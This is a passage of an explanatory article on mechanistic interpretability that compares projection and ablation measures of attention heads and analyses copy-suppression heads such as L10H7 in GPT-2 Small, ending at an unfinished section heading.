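# Copy-suppression and negative attention heads: when a head's direct contribution and the effect of removing it disagree

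## Two ways to measure what an attention head does

A transformer language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token comes next. Attention heads are the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the position where the model makes that prediction. GPT-2 Small, the 2019 OpenAI model whose heads researchers have studied most closely, has twelve layers with twelve heads in each.

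Many heads copy earlier tokens. For example, a head may find a name earlier in the sentence and raise the score of that name as the next token. Other heads mainly lower the model's confidence in particular tokens. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) calls these negative heads. In GPT-2 Small, they mainly perform copy suppression, which means they attend to an earlier token because the model is now predicting it, and lower that token's score.

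Mechanistic interpretability has two standard ways of measuring what a head does. One is to project the head's output onto the vocabulary and see which tokens it favours. The other is to remove the head, run the rest of the model again and see what changes. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) compared the two measures on whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using prompts that call for a fact. The measures correlated poorly except in the late layers, and for most layers and prompts projection gave the larger number. One would expect removal to show at least as large an effect, since it takes away the layer's direct contribution to the prediction and may also break later components that relied on it. A negative head downstream of a copying head is one cause of such a gap.

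### The residual stream and the final scores

Every token position in a transformer has a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Each attention head, and each MLP layer (the block of neurons that accompanies the heads in a layer), computes something from the current vector and adds its output back in. No component overwrites the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, put this additive structure at the centre of their analysis:

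final residual stream = initial embedding + sum of all head outputs + sum of all MLP outputs

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" showed that the heads within one layer act independently. Attention is usually described as stacking the results of all the heads and multiplying the stack by one large matrix, but this is algebraically the same as giving each head its own smaller matrix and adding up the outputs. This is why it makes sense to speak of a single head's contribution.

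Components can only add to the residual stream, so one can undo another's output only by writing the opposite vector. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this, and suggested that it frees up space in the stream.

After the last layer, the model normalises the final vector and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. The dot product of a token's row with the normalised vector is that token's logit. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit means little without a reference point, such as the average logit over the whole vocabulary or the logit of another token. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave GPT-2 Small unfinished prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John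 gave a drink to" and took the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". This logit difference is positive when the correct name, "Mary", is more probable than "John", and a value of 1 means that it is about 2.7 times as probable. A head that raises both logits equally does not change the difference.

The normalisation complicates this sum. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and then applies a learned gain and bias to each entry. Chinchilla uses RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and the bias. Every step is linear except the division. The divisor depends on the whole residual stream, so a change in one head's output slightly rescales every other component's contribution.

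### What a head reads and what it writes

An attention head has two parts. The query-key part determines where the head attends. It computes a query vector from the residual stream at the current position and a key vector at the current and each earlier position, then applies a softmax to the dot products of the query with each key. The resulting attention weights are positive and sum to one. The output-value part determines what the head writes. A fixed linear map turns the residual stream at each attended position into an output vector, and the head sums these vectors in proportion to the attention weights.

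The output-value part of a copying head turns a token's representation into a vector that points along that token's row of the unembedding, while in a copy-suppressing head the vector points in the opposite direction. Either head can have a strong effect on one prompt and almost none on the next, because the query-key part may direct attention to a position with nothing relevant to copy or suppress.

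If the attention weights are frozen, the head's output is a linear function of what it reads. Elhage and colleagues used this by running the model once to record the attention patterns, then running it again with those patterns imposed. In a normal run, the weights depend on the residual stream, and so on everything earlier heads have written there. An earlier head can change a later head's queries or keys, which redirects its attention, or its values, which changes the information it moves. For example, a copying head that writes a name at the final position changes the queries at that position for every head in later layers, and a copy-suppressing head responds to this kind of change.

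### Projecting a head's output

The direct contribution of a head to a token is the part of the token's logit that comes straight from the head's output. To compute it, one takes the output at the position where the model makes its prediction, puts it through the final normalisation with the divisor fixed at its value in the ordinary run, and takes the dot product with the token's row of the unembedding:

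D(h, t) = u(t) · G a(h) / σ

In this formula, a(h) is the head's output (minus the average of its entries if the model uses LayerNorm), G holds the learned gains, σ is the fixed divisor, and u(t) is the token's unembedding row. Many papers call this direct contribution "direct logit attribution". Because every step is linear when σ is fixed, the direct contributions of all the components, including the embedding, add up to the token's logit, apart from a constant from the biases. A head's direct contribution to a logit difference is its contribution to the right token's logit minus its contribution to the wrong token's logit.

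The numbers in different papers are not always on the same scale. When Wang and colleagues plotted how strongly heads wrote towards each name, they left out the normalisation and took the plain dot product with the unembedding row. They had tried to approximate the normalisation, but this was complicated and produced similar plots. These dot products can rank heads, but their values are not logits.

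A projection requires only one run of the model and no choice of replacement value. However, it measures only what a head adds directly to the final sum, not what later components do in response to the head. A head that detects a repeated name and writes a signal for a later head to use may be indispensable even if its direct contribution is near zero.

### Removing a head

Ablating a head means replacing its output with something else and recomputing all later layers. The ablation effect is the value of some metric in the ordinary, "clean" run minus its value in the ablated run, so a positive effect means the head raised the metric. Papers differ on the sign. McGrath and colleagues, for example, subtract the clean value from the ablated one.

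Researchers mostly use three kinds of replacement. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero. Wang and colleagues argue that zero is an arbitrary value, because later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant, and they found that zero ablation gave noisy results. They preferred mean ablation, which substitutes the head's average output over a set of reference prompts. Their reference prompts used the same sentence templates as the original prompts, but with three unrelated names instead of two names, one of which was repeated. The average therefore kept what all such sentences share, such as the fact that the head outputs some name, but not which name.

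Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another prompt. McGrath and colleagues consider this probably the most principled option because every replacement is a vector the head actually produces. A single replacement can be unrepresentative, so they used 15 alternative prompts and averaged the results. This average can differ from the effect of replacing the output once with its mean. For example, if a later neuron responds only when the head's output is large, the mean output might never trigger it even though one resampled output in ten does. The choice of replacement and the choice of metric can both change what an experiment finds about a suppressing head.

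### Direct, indirect and total effect

Projection and ablation measure different causal quantities, and the relation between them is simple enough to write down. A head's output influences the prediction along two kinds of path. It goes straight into the final sum, and it also feeds later heads and MLP layers, which then change their own outputs. Write L(x, y) for the logit that results when the final sum contains x as the head's output while the later components receive y. Let a be the head's clean output and b its replacement. Then:

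- total effect = L(a, a) − L(b, b)
- direct effect = L(a, a) − L(b, a)
- indirect effect = L(a, a) − L(a, b)

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) describe how to measure a head's total, direct and indirect effects. For the total effect, their method replaces the head's output and lets the model run on. For the direct effect, it runs the model as normal, then subtracts the head's output at the very end and adds the replacement. For the indirect effect, it replaces the head's output, lets all later components respond to the change, then swaps the original back in at the end.

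If the divisor of the final normalisation is held fixed, L(x, y) = D(x) + R(y), where D is the head's direct contribution and R is the contribution of everything else. The direct effect is then D(a) − D(b) and the indirect effect is R(a) − R(b). Their sum is D(a) + R(a) − D(b) − R(b), which is the total effect. This holds only if all three effects use the same replacement b. For example, subtracting a direct effect measured under zero ablation from a total effect measured under resample ablation does not give the indirect effect. If the divisor changes with the ablation, the direct and indirect effects add up only approximately to the total effect.

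Under zero ablation, D(b) is zero, so the direct effect equals the direct contribution. Under resample ablation, D(b) is usually small, because the head's output on an unrelated prompt generally has no connection to the token in question. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, which also includes the indirect effect the head has through later components. When projection and removal disagree about a head, the difference is therefore this indirect effect, apart from the normalisation and any trace of the token in the replacement.

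The two measures often agree. Gould and colleagues studied a head in Pythia-1.4B, an openly available language model, that turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "first" into "second". They used resample ablation to measure how much the head reduced the model's loss, which is a measure of how badly the model predicts the actual next token. Prompts that called for such a successor accounted for 33% of the reduction through the head's direct path and 30% of the total reduction, but only 5.8% of the reduction through indirect paths. They took this as some evidence that the head's influence on later components matters little for this behaviour.

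Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which isolates particular routes by replacing a head's output with its output on another prompt along those routes only. In their version, a direct route to the logits can pass through MLP layers but not through other heads. The result can therefore differ from a projection, which excludes the responses of all later components.

### Self-repair

Later components sometimes change their output in a way that makes up for a missing head. This is self-repair, and Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

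self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit when one ablates the head and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect on that logit. Both changes are ablated minus clean. In their example a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. With the signs the other way round, as in the definitions of the three effects, the formula reads direct effect minus total effect, which is the indirect effect with its sign reversed.

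When a head's direct contribution is positive, positive self-repair means that later components compensated for its loss. Negative self-repair means that they did worse without it, which Rushing and Nanda call breakage. For a head that lowers the correct token's logit, however, compensation appears as negative self-repair.

Some of what the formula counts does not come from later heads or MLP layers at all. Rushing and Nanda measure direct effects with the original divisor, but the ablated model computes a new one. If S is the clean divisor and S′ the ablated one, and if no other component reacts, the logit changes by

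Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

A head's output often points roughly the same way as the rest of the residual stream. Removing the head then shortens the vector, so S′ is smaller than S and the normalisation enlarges everything that remains. Suppose a token has a logit of 15, of which a head contributes 0.2, and zero-ablating the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The rescaling adds 0.3 to the logit and the loss of the head's contribution subtracts about 0.2, so the logit rises by roughly 0.1 even though the head had been supporting the token. Rushing and Nanda observed such rises when they zero-ablated a last-layer head in Pythia-160M. In that model, only the normalisation comes after this head, so no suppressing head could have caused them.

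### An invented example with a copier and a suppressor

This example uses made-up numbers and ignores the final normalisation. The rest of the model contributes 1 to a token's logit, and a copying head adds 4. A later head, the suppressor, subtracts half of whatever the copying head added, so it contributes −2 in the clean run. Removing a head means setting its output to zero (zero ablation).

| Run | Base | Copier | Suppressor | Logit | Ablation effect |
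|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | +4 | −2 | 3 | |
| Copier removed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Suppressor removed | 1 | +4 | 0 | 5 | −2 |
| Both removed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The copier's direct effect is 4 and its indirect effect is −2, so its total effect, the drop caused by removing it, is 2. By Rushing and Nanda's formula, the self-repair is −2 − (−4) = 2. This happens because the suppressor has nothing left to suppress, not because another component takes over the copier's role.

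For the suppressor the two measurements agree, at −2 each, since no later component responds to it. The trouble begins when someone treats that −2 as a fixed property of the head. On that assumption the effects of separate removals should add up, and removing both heads should have an effect of 2 + (−2) = 0. The actual effect is 2. The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate ones:

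interaction = E(copier and suppressor) − E(copier) − E(suppressor) = 2 − 2 − (−2) = 2

This is the amount of suppression that depended on the copier, and the same holds in general. Suppose the copier writes c and the suppressor writes −kc − s, where s is the suppression it would apply even without the copier. The separate effects are c − kc for the copier and −kc − s for the suppressor, and the joint effect is c − kc − s. Subtracting the sum of the separate effects from the joint effect cancels s and leaves kc.

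If the suppressor has already been removed, removing the copier lowers the logit from 5 to 1. The projection, which gives the copier a contribution of 4, therefore measures the copier's effect in a model without the suppressor. Rushing and Nanda use similar arithmetic, with an early component that contributes x and a later one that contributes −0.7x. Zero-ablating the early component may change the logit by only 0.3x.

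A positive interaction alone is not enough to identify a suppressor, because a backup head can produce one too. If the second head is instead a backup that writes nothing while the copier is working and +2 when the copier is missing, the clean logit is 5. Removing the copier gives 3, removing the backup head leaves 5, and removing both gives 1. The copier again contributes 4 with an ablation effect of 2, and the interaction is again 4 − 2 − 0 = 2. The two cases differ in the second head's direct contribution in the clean run, which is −2 for the suppressor and 0 for the backup head.

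McGrath and colleagues illustrate the most extreme form of this distinction with two toy circuits in which a first component contributes some amount u. In one circuit, a later component always subtracts everything the first one wrote, which they call erasure, so the output is always zero. In the other, a later component supplies u whenever the first does not, so the output is always u. Removing the first component doesn't change the output of either circuit, even though its direct contribution is u in both.

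A real suppressing head works through attention, so it does not subtract a fixed fraction of what a copier wrote. The copier's prediction changes the head's attention scores, and a softmax turns those scores into the attention that determines the amount of suppression. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the head's score for the predicted token is proportional to the copier's output, and that the only other position has a score of 0. The head puts 98% of its attention on the token at a score of 4, 88% at a score of 2, and 50% at a score of 0. Halving the copier's output from a score of 4 would therefore hardly change the suppression, but removing all of it would make a large difference. If one copying head is removed, others may also keep predicting the token, and part of the suppression would then continue. Researchers cannot tell from a single run of the model how much of the suppression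 depended on one copier, so they have to remove the heads separately and together and compare the results.

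## The heads that write against the right name in GPT-2 Small

Wang and colleagues came across the best-studied suppressing heads while investigating how GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary" in the prompt where John gives someone a drink. They traced the answer back through the network one head at a time. Most of the heads they found help the model choose "Mary", but two make it less likely to do so.

### The task

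Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification. Each sentence introduces two people, mentions one of them again as the person giving or saying something, and stops just before the other person's name. The correct next word is the name that has appeared only once (the indirect object), not the repeated name (the subject). They wrote 15 templates and filled them with 100 English first names and 20 common words for places and objects, all of which GPT-2 encodes as single tokens. The names appear in both orders, so a model that always picked the first name would often be wrong.

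GPT-2 Small does this well. Over 100,000 sentences, it ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the mean logit difference was 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. However, the right name's mean probability was only 49%. Most of the remaining probability must have gone to words other than the two names, which the logit difference does not measure.

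Wang and colleagues explain this performance with a circuit of 26 heads. Heads in the early and middle layers detect that "John" has already occurred. Four heads in layers 7 and 8, the S-Inhibition Heads, carry this information to the last position in the prompt, where it causes later heads to attend to "Mary" rather than "John" and copy "Mary" to the output.

### From the logits back to single heads

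Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the heads that act directly on the prediction. For each head in the model, they replaced its output only along the direct path to the logits, leaving the other heads' outputs unchanged. The replacement output came from a version of the sentence with three random names. They then averaged the change in the logit difference over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

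Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large effect. Patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 lowered the logit difference, so these heads normally raise it. Patching L10H7 or L11H10 raised the logit difference, so these two heads normally lower it. Wang and colleagues named the first three Name Mover Heads and the other two Negative Name Mover Heads.

Holding the other heads fixed matters a lot here, because otherwise later heads make up for most of the loss from removing the Name Movers.

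### Copying and its opposite

The Name Movers put an average of 59% of their attention on the right name. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads simply copy whatever they attend to, and tested this in two ways. In one test, they compared how much attention a head put on a name with how far its output pointed along that name's row of the unembedding. Across 500 sentences, the correlation was above 0.81.

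This result comes from complete sentences in which the heads have only two names to choose from. To check that the heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues also calculated what a head would write if it gave a single name all of its attention. They took the residual stream at the name's position after the first MLP layer, passed it through the head's output-value map, and converted the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the name itself came out among the five highest-scoring tokens:

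copy score = share of samples where the name is in the top 5 of U · LN(W x)

Here x is the residual stream at the name, W is the head's output-value map, LN is the final normalisation and U is the unembedding. All three Name Movers scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%.

The negative copy score uses −W in place of W, so the tokens that the head lowers most get the highest scores. A high negative copy score therefore means that the head lowers a name more than almost any other token in a vocabulary of about 50,000. The negative heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. They otherwise have the same properties as the Name Movers, including strong attention to the names.

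Neither score shows where a head attends in a real sentence. A head that writes against whichever name it attends to would help if it attended to "John", since lowering the wrong name's logit also increases the logit difference. L10H7 and L11H10 reduce the logit difference because they attend to "Mary", the right answer. McDougall and colleagues later traced this attention to the Name Movers, whose prediction of "Mary" causes the negative heads to attend to that name.

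Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, later computed scores of this kind for six models, the largest of which was Llama-3.1 70B. Without running the model, they turned each head's output-value map into a table with an entry for every pair of vocabulary tokens. A head scores highly for name copying if a name's own token often has the highest entry in that name's row, and for name suppression if it often has the lowest. In Llama-3.1 8B, the name-copying score correlated at 0.95 with what the heads wrote on short prompts, and the score for copying tokens in general at 0.73. These prompts ended in the token of interest, and the heads' output was measured at that position. The correlations therefore support using the weights as a guide to what a head writes, but they are weak evidence about when a head attends to a name from later in a sentence.

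### Two heads that seem to damage the task

Judging by these projections alone, two heads in GPT-2 Small, L10H7 and L11H10, make it worse at naming the right person. Removing them confirms this on this task. Wang and colleagues ran their circuit by itself, replacing every attention head outside it with its average output, and got a logit difference of about 3.10. Without the two heads, the circuit's logit difference rose to 4.07.

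Removing one head at a time had a much smaller effect. The logit difference was 3.27 without L10H7 and 3.13 without L11H10, so most of the suppression apparently survived as long as one of the two heads remained. An experimenter who removed only L11H10 from this circuit might have concluded that it hardly matters.

Wang and colleagues also built a simpler circuit without the negative heads, the backup heads and a few others. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit fell short by 0.46. By that measure, leaving out the heads that lower the right name's logit improves the explanation. But the simpler circuit did worse on a stricter test. When the researchers knocked out the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, the model often kept working while the circuit failed.

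### The same behaviour on random tokens

There were already signs that Negative Name Mover heads do something more general than handle names. Earlier in 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues had studied heads that continue repeated sequences (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*). If the text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and raises its logit. Olsson and colleagues tested for this on random tokens repeated in the same order, where knowledge of language doesn't help. To pass, a head had to both attend to the token that came next the first time and raise that token's logit.

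Olsson and colleagues ran the test on models with between 13 million and 13 billion parameters. In the two largest, with 24 and 40 layers, a small number of heads attended to the right earlier token but had a negative score for copying it. They called these "anti-copying prefix-search" heads and listed them among the things they could not explain. They had removed heads only in their small models of up to six layers, so they knew only where the anti-copying heads attended and what those heads wrote.

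In one of those small models, they found a different kind of mismatch. Removing one induction head changed the model's use of context in the opposite direction from removing other induction heads. They had no explanation for this head either.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-2 Small, using sequences of 100 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. Most of the Name Movers and their backups wrote towards the next token, while the negative heads wrote against it. McDougall and colleagues then scored heads in several models on two behaviours: suppressing the right name, and suppressing the next token of a repeated random sequence. They call the second anti-induction. L10H7 ranked highest in GPT-2 Small on both.

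This ranking is good evidence that L10H7 does not specialise in names, because the two tasks have little in common except that both require the model to predict a token from earlier in the prompt. The two scores also correlated strongly across models, but McDougall and colleagues report this only for heads that suppress on both tasks. That comparison would exclude a head that suppressed names but not tokens in random sequences, so the correlation is weaker evidence about negative heads in general than the ranking is about L10H7.

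### Do the heads hedge?

It is odd that training would produce heads that reliably lower the right answer's score. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads help the model hedge. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a confident mistake raises the loss a lot, while extra confidence in a correct prediction barely lowers it.

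As a hypothetical example, suppose a model gives a name a 98% probability in situations where the name follows 90% of the time. If we treat every other continuation as a single outcome, a suppressing head that lowers the name's logit by about 1.7 reduces its probability to 90%.

| Probability given to the name | Loss if the name follows | Loss if it does not | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% (no suppression) | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.41 |
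| 90% (with suppression) | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.33 |

The head makes the prediction worse nine times out of ten but still lowers the average loss. If the name always followed, the head would raise the loss from 0.02 to 0.11.

The indirect object task resembles this last situation. Its sentences are built so that the copied name is always the right answer, and copying is also always right in a repeated random sequence. Neither test could reveal a benefit from hedging even if there were one. Wang and colleagues found that the two heads attend to names, write against the names they attend to, and lower the logit difference on these sentences. They did not test the hedging explanation, which is a guess about all the other text the model processes, where copying an earlier word is often a mistake.

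McDougall and colleagues later found some support for it. They subtracted each head's output from the final logits and measured how the spread of the model's probabilities changed. Most heads concentrate probability on fewer tokens, but L10H7 spreads it out more than any other head, and L11H10 and a third negative head, L8H10, also spread it out noticeably. We would expect roughly this from any head that lowers the leading token, whether or not doing so helps. A second measure is more informative because it compares the model's confidence with how often its predictions are correct. It is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model and 1 for a model that is always certain. By this measure, most heads make GPT-2 Small more overconfident, and the three negative heads make it less so. McDougall and colleagues also write that removing L10H7's direct effect turns the model from overconfident to underconfident.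 Removing a head that reduces overconfidence should instead make the model more overconfident, so one of the two statements is probably a mistake.

Once an English word has appeared in a text, it is usually more likely to appear again, so a model may learn early in training to copy words crudely. Negative heads might then develop to cancel the bad copies, as when a model continues "All's fair in love and" with "love". Better calibration would be a by-product, and the researchers do not claim that it is the reason the heads exist.

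Negative heads may also exist to counteract a tendency built into GPT-2. The model uses the same matrix to encode tokens and to score them at the end, which biases it toward predicting that the current token will immediately repeat. McDougall and colleagues point out that this can't fully explain negative heads, because they also appear in models that use separate matrices. They suggest checking saved copies of a model from different stages of training to see whether negative heads form at the same time as the copying heads they oppose. Even that might not settle what the heads are for in the finished model, since a head can form for one reason and later reduce the loss mainly in another way.

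## What L10H7 does on ordinary text

Sentences like the one about Mary and John cannot show whether L10H7 is useful, because the name it suppresses is always the right answer. McDougall and colleagues therefore studied the head on OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. There too, L10H7 suppresses tokens that the model is about to copy from earlier in the text, but copying them is often a mistake. The main figures are the same in the 2023 preprint and in the 2024 version from BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models.

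### How copy suppression works

The phrase "All's fair in love and" should continue with "war", but components in the earlier layers of GPT-2 Small predict a second "love" because the word has already appeared. At "and", L10H7 attends back to "love", and its output lowers that word's logit. *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a less formal account of the project by McDougall, Conmy and Rushing, reports that without L10H7 the model completes the phrase as "love and love".

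The word "fair" also appears earlier in the phrase, but the model is not especially likely to predict it after "and", so a copy-suppressing head should do little to suppress it. This is how copy suppression differs from a general bias against repeating words.

To find out whether the head really works like this, McDougall and colleagues replaced its output with its average and looked for the places in OpenWebText where the model's loss rose most. The benefit of the head turned out to be very uneven, with 5% of predictions accounting for half of it. They sampled from this 5% and counted a case as copy suppression if one earlier token met three conditions:

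- It was among the model's ten most confident predictions just before L10H7. They measured this with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model.
- It was one of the two tokens that L10H7 attended to most.
- It was one of the ten tokens whose logits L10H7 lowered most.

Of the sampled cases, 80% met all three. For example, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the copied guess is "Adobe" and the right continuation is "passwords". After "successfully stopped cocaine and", they are "cocaine" and "alcohol". The sample contains only predictions where the head helped a lot, so the 80% does not measure how much of the head's overall behavior is copy suppression.

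### What the head writes

The calculation behind the negative copy score for names also works for every token in the vocabulary. If L10H7 puts all of its attention on a single token, the amounts that it adds to the logits form one column of the matrix

M = U · W_OV · E

Here each column of E is the vector that represents one token inside the model, W_OV is the head's output-value map, and U is the unembedding. The entry in row i and column j is what the head adds to the logit of token i when it attends to token j, before the final normalisation rescales it. The diagonal entries show how attending to a token affects that token's own logit.

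McDougall and colleagues used each token's vector after the first MLP layer as E, with attention switched off so that no other token could influence it. They call this the effective embedding. The original embedding seems to matter little after that layer. When they subtracted it from the residual stream at that point, the average loss over 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

For 84.70% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the diagonal entry was among the ten most negative in its column. When the head attends to one of these tokens, it lowers at most nine other tokens more than that one. For 98.86% of tokens, the diagonal entry was in the bottom 5% of the column. These are rankings, so they don't show how large the suppression is.

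In real text, the vector at a position also carries information about the surrounding words, which could change what the head writes. To check this, the researchers took pairs of positions in OpenWebText where L10H7 put more than 10% of its attention from the later position on the earlier one. In 78.24% of the pairs, the token at the earlier position was among the ten that the head lowered most. This is close to the earlier figure of 84.70%, which suggests that the matrix also describes the head well in real text.

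Many of the exceptions are function words. "Of", "the", "that", "their" and "to" are among the tokens that L10H7 suppresses least when it attends to them.

The head also suppresses tokens closely related to the attended token. In 42% of the pairs, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of these cases, the most suppressed token was a variant of the attended token, such as a plural, a form with different capitalisation, or another word with the same root. For instance, in a recipe that begins "Wrap up the salmon fillets", the head attends to "Wrap" and suppresses "wrapping" later in the sentence.

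Related tokens have similar unembedding rows, so a vector that lowers one also tends to lower the other. But similarity alone would not normally lower a related token more than the attended token. Where this happened, the average cosine similarity between the two was 0.52, and McDougall and colleagues think similarity explains only part of the effect. They suggest that "semantic copy suppression" might be a better name for what the head does.

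### Where the head attends

The second half of the argument concerns the query-key part of L10H7. The relevant matrix is

N = U · W_QK · E

where W_QK combines the head's query and key maps. Row i represents a position where the model is predicting token i, and column j represents an earlier position that contains token j. The entry is the attention score that the head would give to this combination. If the head attends to the token that the model is predicting, the diagonal entry should be the largest in its row. This was true for 95.72% of the rows.

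By itself, this result is weaker than it looks. GPT-2 Small has tied embeddings (it uses one matrix for both encoding and scoring tokens), so the vector for "the model predicts 'love'" closely resembles the vector for "the current token is 'love'". A head that only attends to earlier copies of the current token, like the heads that detect the repeated name in the Mary and John sentences, could therefore also produce large diagonal entries.

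As a baseline, McDougall and colleagues replaced the predicted token's unembedding row on the query side with the token's effective embedding, so that queries and keys represented tokens in the same way. A head that only matched similar vectors should do at least as well with this change. The median rank of the diagonal entry was 1 with the unembedding as the query, but between 64 and 79 with embeddings on both sides, depending on the exact choice of embedding.

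L3H0, one of the heads that detect repeated tokens, showed the opposite pattern. Its median rank was 2 with embeddings on both sides and more than 1,900 with the unembedding as the query. For the Name Movers, no combination gave a median rank better than 561. The test thus separates L10H7 from heads that match duplicates and heads that copy. L10H7's rank of 64 out of about 50,000 is still high, so it also has some tendency to attend to copies of the current token, though much less than to copies of the predicted token.

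Researchers could use the same test to search for suppressing heads in other models. When McDougall and colleagues applied it to every head in GPT-2 Medium, the two heads that stood out most were among the three that wrote most strongly against the correct name in the indirect object task.

An experiment on the Mary and John sentences gives causal evidence for the same account. McDougall and colleagues replaced the input that the negative heads received from the Name Movers with the Name Movers' output on sentences with other names. L10H7 then attended almost equally to the two names. On average, its attention to the right name was only 0.08 higher than its attention to the first mention of the wrong one, and for L11H10 the gap was 0.0006. Both names were still in the sentence, so their presence alone does not explain why the heads normally attend more to "Mary".

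### Most of the head's effect is direct

These matrices leave out anything that L10H7 does through later components. To measure this indirect effect, McDougall and colleagues mean-ablated the head along some paths while leaving others intact. The model's average loss on OpenWebText was a little over 3.03. Ablating only the direct path to the logits raised the loss by 0.0102, while ablating only the indirect paths raised it by 0.0016. Up to half of the indirect effect runs through L11H10.

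Both numbers come from the paper's plot. A footnote in the paper instead lists L10H7 among the heads whose direct path changes the loss by more than 0.05. The plot's loss axis spans only about 0.014, so the footnote is probably wrong by a factor of ten.

An increase of 0.0102 is about 0.3% of the model's loss. This is the effect of one head out of 144, averaged over all the text, including the many places where the model isn't about to copy anything. How far projection can be trusted depends more on the ratio of direct to indirect effects than on their size. The direct path has more than six times the effect of the indirect paths, so a projection of L10H7's output captures the main route by which the head affects the loss.

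### Deleting everything except copy suppression

The two matrices show that L10H7 can perform copy suppression, but not how much of the head's effect copy suppression explains. To measure this, McDougall and colleagues designed copy-suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA), which deletes everything the head does except copy suppression. If the model's predictions barely change, the deleted parts were unimportant.

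Let r(S) be the vector that an earlier position S adds to the head's output, after multiplying by the head's attention to S. CSPA changes the sum of these vectors in two ways.

For the first change, CSPA uses the logit lens to measure how strongly the model predicts each earlier token just before L10H7. It keeps the contributions from the 5% of tokens with the highest predicted probability and replaces the other contributions with their averages. In the example, it keeps the contribution from "love" and replaces those from words such as "fair".

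The second change restricts what the head can write. From each remaining vector, CSPA keeps only the part that lies along the attended token's own unembedding row, and only if this part lowers the token's logit:

kept part of r(S) = min(0, r(S) · û(S)) û(S)

Here û(S) is the unembedding row of the token at S, scaled to length 1. If the dot product is positive, the head is raising the token's logit, and the formula sets the head's contribution to zero. For "love", the formula leaves only a vector pointing directly away from the row for "love".

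The researchers then compared the model's predictions with and without the change. They used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(t) log(p(t) / q(t))

The sum runs over all tokens t, with p(t) the normal probability and q(t) the probability after the ablation. A divergence of 0 means that the ablation changed nothing. For comparison, they also measured the divergence when they replaced the head's whole direct effect with its mean. The share of the effect that copy suppression explains is

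effect explained = 1 − D_CSPA / D_MA

where D_CSPA and D_MA are the average divergences under CSPA and under mean ablation. If CSPA changed the predictions as much as removing the head's direct effect, the result would be 0%.

CSPA explained 76.9% of L10H7's effect. Restricting only the positions preserved 95.2% of the effect, while restricting only what the head writes preserved 81.1%, so most of the loss comes from the second restriction. This may be partly due to semantic suppression, since CSPA discards much of what the head does to "prison" when it attends to "prisons". CSPA explained more of the effect where the head mattered more, reaching 88.1% in the 1% of cases where mean ablation changed the predictions most.

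### How far to trust the 76.9%

Copy suppression appears to account for about three quarters of what the head does, but this figure depends on the metric, the baseline and what CSPA leaves untouched.

McDougall and colleagues applied the same procedure to every head in the last three layers. L10H7 had the highest score, but the ablations also preserved more than 50% of the effect of many other heads, most of which are not negative heads. The 76.9% should therefore be compared with the scores of ordinary heads rather than with zero. L10H7's lead over those heads is smaller than the 76.9% figure alone implies, but it is still evidence that copy suppression describes L10H7 particularly well.

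KL divergence also gives little weight to tokens the model gives a low probability, even when one of them is the correct next token. Suppose an ablation halves a token's probability from 0.1% to 0.05% and spreads the difference over all other tokens. The KL divergence is only about 0.0002, but if that token comes next, the loss rises by 0.69. CSPA is likely to miss such cases because it keeps only contributions from tokens that the model strongly predicts. In their post about the project, McDougall and colleagues say they used KL divergence for many of their measurements before they realised it had this limitation.

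They therefore repeated the calculation using loss, in two ways. Comparing the average change in loss under CSPA with the average change under mean ablation gives 82%. Taking the absolute value of each change before averaging gives only 45%.

The gap is possible because errors in opposite directions cancel in the first calculation. The following numbers are invented and cover just two predictions:

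| | Prediction 1 | Prediction 2 | Average change | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation | +0.30 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| CSPA | +0.13 | −0.09 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Effect explained | | | 80% | 45% |

In this example, CSPA reproduces the head's overall benefit quite well, although its second prediction is almost as wrong as mean ablation's. For L10H7, the 82% means that copy suppression accounts for most of the head's net benefit. The 45% means that it accounts for less than half of the head's effect on individual predictions when every change in loss counts equally. This second measure rises to 73.3% in the 1% of cases with the largest changes in loss, so most of the unexplained effect is in cases where the head matters less.

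### What makes the head attend

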